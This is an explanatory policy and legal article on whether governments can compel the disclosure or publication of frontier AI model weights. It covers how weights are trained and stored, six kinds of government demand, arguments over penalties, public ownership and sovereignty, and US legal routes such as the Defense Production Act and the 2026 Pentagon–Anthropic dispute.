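# Compelled Disclosure and Publication of Proprietary AI Model Weights

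## What are model weights, and what could a government demand?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. Together with the software that runs them, they determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. Most developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time, keep the weights secret and sell access to the models as an online service.

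A government that wants more than that service offers could impose compelled disclosure, a legal duty to show or give the weights to a government, court or inspector, who may have to keep them secret. Or it could impose compelled publication, in which the government releases the weights to everyone, or orders the developer to do so, without the developer's free consent. As of late October 2026, no government appears to have forced the publication of a frontier model's weights, but governments have made or considered several milder demands.

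### How training produces weights

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted for the US Congress in July 2026, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted during training and helps determine how the model turns an input into an output.

For a language model the input is text, and the output is a probability for every possible next fragment of text. In between, the software multiplies and adds its way through many layers of weights. Training starts from more or less random numbers, so the first predictions are useless. The training program feeds the model a passage, compares the prediction with the fragment that really came next, and works out for each weight how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

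new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error ÷ change in weight)

After many rounds of training on a very large body of text, the weights encode what the model has learned. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights and behaviour, for instance so that it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. Such refusals are one kind of safeguard, or measure against misuse. Developers train some safeguards into the weights and apply others, such as filters on what users type, in the service around the model. A copy of the weights includes only the safeguards trained into them.

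The individual numbers in the file mean nothing to a human reader. To learn anything from them, an official would have to run the model (engineers call this inference) or examine it with specialist tools. A demand for weights therefore differs from a demand for a company's emails, which an investigator can read directly.

### How large is the file?

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes a convenient example because its weights are public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch page for the model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which for present purposes is another word for weights. The company stores most of them in a compressed format that uses 4 bits per number. The arithmetic is short:

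- 2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits
- 11.2 trillion bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes
- 11.2 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 11,200 seconds, or a little over three hours on a 1-gigabit connection

The actual download is somewhat bigger. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put it at 1.56 terabytes on the day of release, which takes about three and a half hours on the same connection. It is bigger because the 4-bit format needs an extra scaling number for each small group of weights, and because parts of the model are not in 4-bit form. *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a modified version posted by another user, comes with a list of these parts, including the attention layers and the components that process images.

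A thief or an inspector would need the whole file. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card explains that the model divides most of its weights among 896 "experts" and uses only 16 of them for any one fragment of text, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time, under 4% of the total. But the choice of experts changes from one fragment to the next, so the machine has to keep all of them available. The whole file fits on one ordinary 2-terabyte drive, but Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more specialised chips to run the model.

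### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret and lets others use it only through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Kimi K3, for example, is open-weight, but NVIDIA's catalogue lists the size of its training data and the methods of collecting and labelling that data as undisclosed.

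*Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says a fully open-source model must come with its code, tooling and training data as well as its weights, or at least an auditable account of that data in place of the data itself. James Landay, a director of the institute, calls releasing only the weights "open distribution", because people can run the model but cannot see what went into it or why it behaves as it does.

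Model weights described as "open" can still come with conditions. Willison points out that under K3's licence, any business that sells access to hosted models and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using the model commercially. He also notes that the company consistently avoids the phrase "open source". A government that published someone else's weights would also have to decide on what terms, if any, others could use them.

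An order to "hand over the model" is therefore ambiguous. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that policymakers inherited a false choice between open and closed from ordinary software. They divide an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that the developer gives the model), operational controls and records, the application layer and the people involved. Each can be more or less open independently of the others. An order for the weights alone would reach only one of the eight. Much of the policy debate focuses on weights because they are the component that lets its holder run the model, but they would tell a regulator little about how the developer built it.

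### Six demands, from mildest to strongest

The demands a government could make differ in how much it learns, and they differ even more in where the file ends up.

| Demand | Who holds the file afterwards | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about the model | The developer | Yes, as far as the weights go; officials keep what they have read |
| Tests through an interface | The developer | Yes, by closing the connection |
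| Inspection of the weights on the company's premises | The developer, provided inspectors take no copy | Mostly; inspectors leave with knowledge but without the file |
| A copy in government custody | The developer and the government | In part; the government can delete its copy, but the developer cannot easily confirm it |
| Use on the government's terms | The developer, the government or both | Control can go back to the developer; the effects of the use remain |
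| Publication | Anyone who downloads it | No |

**Documents.** The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish a written framework for managing catastrophic risk and pay for an independent audit of their compliance each year. Such documents are easy to demand but also easy to write vaguely. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how much a self-interested developer could conceal from auditors. Using models that predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay, they tried two tricks. One was editing a model's parameters by hand to reverse the decision on a chosen person, and the other was training more than 2,000 models on each dataset and keeping the one that gave the desired answer. Both tricks worked on many individual cases while overall accuracy stayed within 1% of the best honest model. In their analysis, neither documents nor outside testing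 would expose either trick. Access to the training data and code would expose the hand edits, but catching the cherry-picking also required the developer to register its plan in advance. These were small prediction models, so the result applies to frontier models only by analogy, but it suggests that an auditor who had the weights without the code and data behind them would have to guess how they were produced.

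A government could demand **tests through an interface**, in which officials send the model questions and study the answers while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Specialists call this black-box access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what evaluators need beyond an ordinary user's account: a version without safeguards, to find the upper limit of what the model can do; the probabilities behind each answer; and some assurance that the version under test is the one customers will get, since a developer could otherwise swap it. Evaluators also want to keep their test questions secret, but the questions pass through the developer's servers, where the developer could record them and train its next model to do well on them.

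US policy in 2026 has relied on voluntary testing. A recent executive order depends on developers choosing to offer models for testing before release, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. In June the government was reportedly asking Meta to share its models for review, as Moon (2026) wrote in Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. In such reports, "share" could mean providing a login or a copy of the weights file, which are very different requests for the developer.

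**Inspection on the premises.** An inspector with white-box access can examine the weights and watch the intermediate calculations as the model works. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this permits stronger tests than questions and answers alone, including automated searches for inputs that break the safeguards. It also brings the inspector closer to what the developer most wants to protect. Bucknall and colleagues note that some companies have reason to keep the raw weights even from part of their own staff, and that a developer may also want to hide intermediate calculations if an outsider could use them to reconstruct the model.

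The clearest proposal for putting a copy of a model's weights in government custody is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. Their developers would have to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, materials that could include the weights, the underlying code and the training data. A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The testing programme would be partly classified and would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill makes no provision for publishing, returning or deleting the weights. The AGORA database still listed it as "proposed" in February 2026.

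A closed model can also reach a government computer by agreement. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes the partnership that led to the installation, with scientists from three national laboratories sharing the machine. A computer cannot run a model without its weights, so the case shows that a developer will place a closed model inside a government facility when it likes the terms, but it sets no precedent for compelling a developer to do so.

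A government could direct what the developer does with the model, or take over running it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would direct the Secretary of Energy to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if such a system seems likely to arise. The US government has already used a milder form of control. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to immediately restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the Commerce Department later lifted the order, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Stanford HAI describes a more drastic effect, with both models going fully offline. In both accounts the weights never left the company, which is why the government could reverse the restriction.

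**Publication.** The last demand puts the file on the open internet. The developer and the government keep their copies and so does everybody else.

Each of these demands would require the developer to supply the weights. A government might instead try model extraction, which means recovering some or all of a model's parameters from its outputs. It might also try distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs to imitate its behaviour. Neither method requires an order to hand anything over.

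### Why publication differs in kind

If a government demands the weights for its own use, or demands anything less, everyone who lawfully holds the file could in principle be listed. A court can order those people to keep the file secret, return it or stop using it, and can punish them if they don't. After publication, a court can't do this for every holder, because nobody could list them all.

Kimi K3 shows how quickly published weights spread. On the day they came out, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Other users then repackaged it. hudabey's *Kimi K3 GGUF* converts the file to a format for other software, and Kimi-K3-W4AFP8 goes further by re-encoding most of the weights. These copies would remain even if Moonshot AI withdrew its own download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks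 of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. K3's licence likewise still has force against large hosting businesses, which can be found and sued. Publication therefore ends control over who has the file, but not all influence over what large, visible companies do with it.

Weights can qualify as a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Confidential disclosure can preserve that secrecy, but publication destroys it. In the United States, this raises the question of whether compelled publication is a taking. Under the Fifth Amendment, a taking occurs when the government acquires or destroys private property for public use, and it requires just compensation. For safety, the relevant measure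 is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools.

Weights disclosed only to a government can still end up published. Each additional copy could be stolen, and a thief may publish what an agency promised to guard. The FRONTIER Act classes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", in the same list as loss of control of the model. The chance of publication depends on the agency's security, which a developer under order cannot choose.

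### Is there any precedent?

There appears to be no precedent, as of late October 2026, for forcing a developer to publish a frontier model's weights. Washington has mostly pushed in the opposite direction. CNA reports that in September a bipartisan group of senators debated a power to block the release of unsafe models, and that in July House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a change that could call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Even advocates of more openness have stopped short of compulsion. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes offering developers protection from antitrust law if they commit to scheduled open-weight releases, an offer they could decline.

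Whether government access to models short of publication has been voluntary is harder to judge. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an opinion piece from a libertarian think tank, reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, expects the government to use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A developer that hands over a model after hearing this has not chosen freely, even if no one ordered it to. The terms of access are also partly hidden. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that the administration had still not released its framework for AI models, so even which models it covers was unclear. An agency could hold a closed model's weights under such terms without the public knowing, but people would notice if it published a frontier model. The lack of any known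 case is therefore much better evidence that no agency has published such weights than that no agency holds them.

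## Why would a government want weights handed over or published?

Whether a government should demand weights, and in what form, depends on why it wants them. It might want to punish a developer that trained on data it had no right to use, or to give the public a model that the public's writing made possible. Both are reasons to have the weights published. A government might instead fear that a foreign supplier will cut off its access, or believe that AI is too important to leave in private hands. Those are reasons to seek its own copy of the weights or a stake in the company, and publication could even be counterproductive.

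### A penalty for unlawful training

In December 2024 the privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff argued in The Register, a technology news site, that illegally trained models should become public domain, so that nobody holds exclusive rights in them. For a closed model, this would have to include publishing the weights, because people cannot use weights they have no access to, even with permission.

US regulators have so far preferred to have such models destroyed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first ordered a company to delete its models in 2019, in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *The Deletion Remedy* that a company that had to delete only its training data could keep profiting from what it did wrong, because it would still have the model.

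The FTC's orders cover anything that "originated, in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, since a single tainted file in the training set is enough to condemn the whole model. It makes no difference whether that file contributed anything to the model's value, whether the company knew about it, or how much harm it did. Suppose that unlawful records make up one ten-thousandth of the training data for a model worth $10 billion, and that they are no more useful than the rest. Their share of the value is then:

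$10 billion × 0.0001 = $1 million

Deletion would cost the developer ten thousand times that. FTC officials have compared the remedy to disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up the gains from its wrongdoing. But Wilf-Townsend points out that disgorgement must be proportionate to those gains and requires proof that the wrongdoing caused them. He thinks the FTC's orders up to 2025 were plausibly reasonable, but he worries about larger models and private lawsuits, where the threat of deletion could turn a small claim into a threat to the whole company.

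If any unlawful file were enough to trigger forced publication, the developer's loss would bear no relation to the wrong, as with deletion. The developer would lose less than it would from deletion because it would keep its copy, but a mistake would be harder to repair. Nobody could make a published model secret again, while a developer could retrain a wrongly deleted one, though at great expense.

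The best argument for Hanff's proposal is probably that publication, unlike deletion, doesn't destroy something useful. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider the harm that deletion would do to third parties, along with the developer's culpability and any narrower remedy. A hospital that relies on a model would suffer from its deletion but could keep using published weights.

Publication would often leave the people whose data the developer misused worse off, though. Someone whose private records went into a model presumably wants fewer people to have it, and publication would give it to everyone. A novelist whose books the developer copied without permission could download the model for free, but so could people who had lost nothing. Publication is therefore a poor remedy for privacy violations, the kind of case for which the FTC developed deletion. Deletion itself has a weak legal basis.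 When Wilf-Townsend was writing, no statute dealt specifically with it and no court had ruled on it, so the FTC was relying on its general powers.

### Does the public own a model trained on its writing?

The argument for common ownership is that language models learn from text that millions of people wrote, so the resulting models belong to all of them. This argument applies even if no one broke the law. Only publishing the weights would satisfy it, because a government agency given a private copy could withhold the model from those people.

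Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, supports the factual premise. He describes the web pages, digitised books and code that developers train on as "the shared commons of the public internet". He argues that rivals can collect the same text, so it gives no developer a lasting advantage. He doesn't conclude that the public owns the models.

That conclusion would need a further step, because much of the text that anyone can read still belongs to particular authors and publishers. Grogan recounts that OpenAI told the UK government it would be "impossible" to train modern AI systems without copyrighted material. If those authors have a claim, the natural remedy is to pay them, and giving everyone a free model doesn't do that.

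A model's abilities also depend on more than the text it was trained on. Grogan attributes much of what users experience as a model's ability to the work developers do after the first round of training, such as fine-tuning. A developer could fairly reply that the public has a claim, at most, to the model as it was before that work. Publishing only this earlier version would match the claim more closely, but that version would lack the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse some requests.

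Others make a narrower demand, based on what the public has contributed. In Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argue that US agencies should, whenever possible, use open-source licences to release the AI tools they build. This would extend an existing rule for software, which Congress wrote into law in the SHARE IT Act of 2024. Because their argument depends on public funding, it wouldn't apply to a frontier model that private investors paid for.

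Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, comes closer to the commons argument because he counts public datasets among the kinds of support for which AI companies owe something in return. He wants them to provide cheap computing for universities and start-ups, access for public-interest researchers, retraining for workers, and AI tools for schools and hospitals. A government could secure all of these while the weights stayed secret.

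### Protection against losing access

A government that uses a closed model depends on the developer and on the developer's home government. Washington's June 2026 order against Anthropic demonstrated this dependence. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the order to the models' hacking capabilities. Washington later lifted it, but according to an article in Lawfare, this did not restore trust among users abroad. The Japanese company Sakana now advertises a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has urged customers around the world to turn to open weights.

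Grogan argues that a government that holds the weights can use the model on its own terms, even if the vendor changes its policies or runs into financial trouble. The government also keeps control of its records. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* gives the example of a federal judge who ordered OpenAI to hand 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers, whereas a ministry that ran its own copy of a model would have its conversations on its own machines.

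Many governments have already acted on this reasoning without compelling anyone to hand over weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 projects to build language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both, so more than half used weights that someone else chose to publish. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people who looked at the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped to fund, discovered that it was based on China's DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Alibaba's Qwen.

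If open-weight models were as good as closed ones, no government would need to compel a developer to release its weights. But a government that needs the very best model still can't download it. Judging by the rankings, open-weight models seem to be slightly behind, although Grogan claims they have caught up. According to the Atlantic Council, the best open-weight model in mid-July 2026, Kimi K3, ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

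New open-weight models could also become scarce. In July Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options included barring public release, according to The Wire China (2026). On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, and that the controls would cover the weights of some models with at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten world ranking. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold.

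The draft is milder than it sounds because it excludes technology that is already public and promises streamlined licensing for open-source exports. The public could comment until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). But one part, the requirement that exporters of the listed technologies register before they export, took effect immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open-weight models.

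Shivam also reports that foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services online. If Beijing refused licences for new weights, users abroad would have only access that the supplier could withdraw. Governments that had already downloaded a model could keep running it, though it would fall further behind with each new release.

Critics doubt that holding weights brings independence. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models replaces one dependency with another. Another article in Lawfare compares these models to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese companies entered foreign telephone networks. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its own network. The article argues that weights play the same role today because they are nearly free but useless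 without the surrounding technology.

The United States has a version of the same worry. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 congressional report on American companies' reliance on Chinese models. In August, 60% of American requests through the marketplace OpenRouter, measured by amount of text, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren's preferred remedy is for the US to kick-start its own open-weight models.

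These critics are right that a country with weights still needs chips, engineers and, eventually, a newer model. But a government with its own copy has time to find them, whereas one that relies on an online service can lose the model overnight. Governments have relied on published weights because those were available, but a private copy under a firm contract would give them the same protection.

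### Public ownership and military use

Some politicians want the public to own a share of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the US government should own half of each large one. Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or splitting profits. Kalash cites reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government 5%. India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which has had public support. Kalash thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize a developer outright, but he argues that nationalisation usually begins with steps like these and that by this standard it is already under way.

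Adam Thierer argues against all of it in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees a market as a process of discovery, in which companies try different ideas and competition shows which work. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and he expects those decisions to be political. He also fears for free speech. To share the wealth or reduce the risks, he would prefer broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

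Thierer's argument is strongest against a seizure, or a stake large enough to let officials run the company. He also applies it to small stakes and profit-sharing, but it is less convincing there because a shareholder without votes doesn't choose technical approaches. The problem with a small stake is that it creates a conflict of interest. As Kalash says, a state that profits from a company may be slower to investigate it or to enforce competition law against it. He would put the shares in a separate public fund, cap or suspend their voting rights, and keep them away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. That would reduce the conflict, though the government as a whole would still gain when the company did well.

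Shares alone wouldn't give a government the weights, because the company owns the file and a minority shareholder can't simply take a copy. A government that took over the whole company would get the weights, along with the staff and computers needed to use them, but it would have a financial reason to keep them secret. If publication cut a company's value by $100 billion, a government with half the shares would lose $50 billion. Sanders's proposal is therefore hard to reconcile with the argument for common ownership of the model, even though both are based on the public's interest in AI.

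Armed forces have even less use for publication. They need a working copy on their own machines, which no supplier can switch off or restrict. Grogan reads the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 as a refusal to let private companies' usage policies decide what the military does with AI. Publishing the model would remove those restrictions for every rival army as well as for the Pentagon. Anthropic makes a similar point about China, warning that the greatest danger may come from a model that Chinese developers build secretly and give only to their country's army. A defence ministry can still benefit from open-weight models, which give it more suppliers to choose from and software it can run on isolated networks, but it has no reason to publish a model that puts it ahead of its rivals.

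## Can the US government order a company to hand over its weights?

No federal statute appears to expressly authorize officials to demand a copy of a model's weights, so the government would have to use a law written for another purpose. The Defense Production Act comes closest. It dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Criminal investigators, regulators and people suing a company can also see its secrets in particular cases, and an agency that buys AI can bargain for better terms. All of these routes are more likely to give officials a copy of the weights, or at least a chance to inspect them, than to make the weights public.

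### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

The Act's main powers will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again. They were due to lapse on 30 September, but a stopgap spending law, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2026), postponed the date. The president signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

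The administration has continued to use the Act. In October it announced that it would use the Act to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. The Act's new expiry date is also the day government funding runs out, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another round of short extensions among the likely outcomes.

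### Priority orders, compelled contracts and allocation

Title I of the Act contains the powers to compel. *Priority in contracts and orders*, in the U.S. Code, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work.

**Priority orders** are routine. An agency rates its order DO or DX under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations*. DO orders go ahead of unrated commercial ones, and DX orders go ahead of both. At an AI company, a rated order would give the Pentagon the same service as other customers, but its requests would be handled first when the servers are busy. It would get the weights this way only if the company already supplied copies of them, which closed developers normally don't.

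To obtain a copy of the weights, the government would have to write a contract for one and make the company accept it. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that it is unclear whether such **compelled contracts** can cover something a company doesn't already sell. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency say they can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly, and it didn't. The Act's wording supports him, because it lets the president require acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests a power over whose order comes first and not over what the company sells.

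The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a court would treat the weights as an existing product or a new one. The government could call them an existing product, since the developer already copies them to new servers whenever it expands and could deliver another copy without new engineering. The developer could answer that it sells access to a service under conditions, and that a copy of the weights without those conditions would be a new product it has never offered.

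The company could also argue that the weights are the means of making a product rather than a product themselves, and that an order for steel doesn't entitle the buyer to the furnace. This seems the most accurate description of a closed developer's business, since every answer it sells comes from running the weights and ordinary customers never receive them. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that hands over a copy of its weights can keep operating as before, unlike a steelmaker that gives up its furnace.

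The Commerce Department's regulations help the developer. The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets the procedures for placing and accepting rated orders. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a company may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A developer that has never let a copy of its weights out of its control fits this description well.

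OpenAI might find it harder to use this rule, because its o3 model ran on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos in 2025. It could reply that a partnership on agreed terms isn't a sale, and that an order for its newest model would be for a different item. Even where these grounds for refusal apply, the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept the order.

The **allocation** power has broader wording. The president may allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, but Baker finds that presidents have barely used it since. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording arguably favours the government when it only wants an existing service on different terms.

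The weights might well count as "materials", which the Act defines to include products and the technical information that goes with them. But allocation is meant for sharing out scarce resources, and copying the weights doesn't reduce the developer's supply. Computing power is scarce, so an order to reserve part of a data centre for military work would look much more like rationing copper. A government that urgently needed to run a model might therefore do better to allocate the machines and leave the weights with the developer.

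Publication would be even harder to justify under Title I. Section 4511(b) bars the president from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. He must also find that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. Releasing a model to everyone would be general distribution, and it's hard to think of a defence need that this would meet but giving the government a private copy wouldn't.

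The Act's history supports the same reading. As passed in 1950, it also let the president requisition equipment and materials in return for compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A court could infer that the remaining powers allow the government to direct how companies do business but not to take their property. The Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. That power was written for factories and mines, and using it to seize a data centre to get the model weights stored there would be new.

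Judges would probably also consider the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive can exercise a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used it in February 2026 to strike down most of the administration's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein points out that Congress clearly authorised some compulsion in the Defense Production Act, which is openly a law for directing the economy. But he argues that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. A demand for the weights goes well beyond that because the developer, though it wouldn't have to build anything, would lose sole control of what may be its most valuable asset.

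### The power to gather information

Title VII of the Act separately lets the president collect information by requiring reports, issuing subpoenas, and inspecting a company's records, premises and property (50 U.S.C. 4555). President Biden relied on Title VII in 2023 when he ordered developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, who held the weights, and how the weights were protected. The order did not require developers to hand over the weights themselves. President Trump later revoked it.

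Officials might also have been able to demand the file itself. The weights are literally information, and the power to inspect property would support at least an examination on the company's premises. But the demand has to serve the administration or enforcement of the Act, which includes studying what American industry can supply for defence. Officials must also define the scope and purpose of the inquiry beforehand and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. They could perhaps justify keeping a copy long enough to test it, but hardly using it to plan operations or write software, because that isn't gathering information about industry.

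The section also bars officials from publishing or disclosing the information they collect if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison.

Under these limits, the president could publish the weights only by determining that keeping them secret harms national defence. He makes that determination himself, but few people would believe it of a frontier model, because publication would also give the model to rival militaries. Even then, the developer could sue over compensation and free speech.

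### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, though apparently not to get a copy of the weights. The Pentagon had signed a contract with Anthropic that barred the use of Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts include the phrase "any lawful use" within 180 days.

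On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to agree to the Pentagon's terms. He warned that if it refused, the government could use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology on those terms.

Rozenshtein, writing the next day, considered two things this could mean. The more likely was that the Pentagon wanted the same Claude without the limits in the contract. The government could then argue that it was asking for an existing product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that its limits were part of the product. He quoted another analyst, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither argument was "a slam dunk".

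The more extreme possibility was that the government would make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which does grant powers to compel, but Rozenshtein thinks courts might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product. That objection is weaker against a demand for weights, because they already exist and the company would not have to build anything.

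The deadline passed without an order under the Act. On Friday 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and gave the military six months to switch to other suppliers. He also announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. The ban could have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, which are Pentagon contractors and provide its computing power.

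*Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that Hegseth exceeded his authority. He appears to have relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts without notice or a chance to respond. The law addresses the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Endrias and Rozenshtein read this as covering hidden hostile acts, not a restriction the Pentagon knew about when it signed the contract. They also find nothing in the law that lets Hegseth control what contractors buy and sell outside their government work. Before Anthropic, the only publicly reported use of this law, or of a related one covering other agencies, was an order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

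The government's concern about reliability is reasonable, because a supplier that can forbid certain uses during a war is a weak point. But the Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. Its public statements were also hard to reconcile. Within a week, officials had treated Claude as so essential that they might compel Anthropic to supply it, and as so dangerous that every agency had to drop it. Yet Hegseth was willing to keep it on military networks for another six months. The day after the designation, OpenAI announced its own classified contract, which it claimed included limits much like Anthropic's.

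Anthropic sued to overturn the designation. The case was unresolved in early June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In August the administration was still defending the designation in federal court, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

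Hegseth never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether the Act could compel Anthropic to meet his demands. But Baker notes that the mere possibility of a legal power is sometimes enough to get a company to cooperate. A developer that feared losing its federal business might agree to install its weights on a government computer without any order. Anthropic, however, refused Hegseth's demands, and the Pentagon then planned to do without the technology it had wanted on better terms.

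### Warrants, subpoenas and civil lawsuits

Law enforcement can sometimes copy a file without the owner's consent. To get a search warrant, federal investigators must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime or something used to commit one. If prosecutors suspected a company of stealing a rival's weights, the company's copy would be central evidence, and investigators could seize or copy it under a warrant. They could not get a warrant just because the army wanted a better model.

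Grand juries and regulators can also subpoena material relevant to an investigation, and the company can ask a court to cancel or narrow an excessive demand. The company would often have a good case for narrowing a demand for weights. For example, an agency that wanted to know whether a developer had misused personal data would learn more from the training records than from the weights. The FTC can demand confidential material in its investigations, but its governing statute forbids it to publish trade secrets it obtains from companies.

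In a civil lawsuit, each side can inspect the other's relevant files, including electronic ones, through a process called discovery. The judge weighs how useful the material is against the burden of providing it, and can issue a protective order that limits who sees it. In software cases, experts often read source code on a locked computer with no internet connection. Authors suing OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement in 2024 for inspecting its training data.

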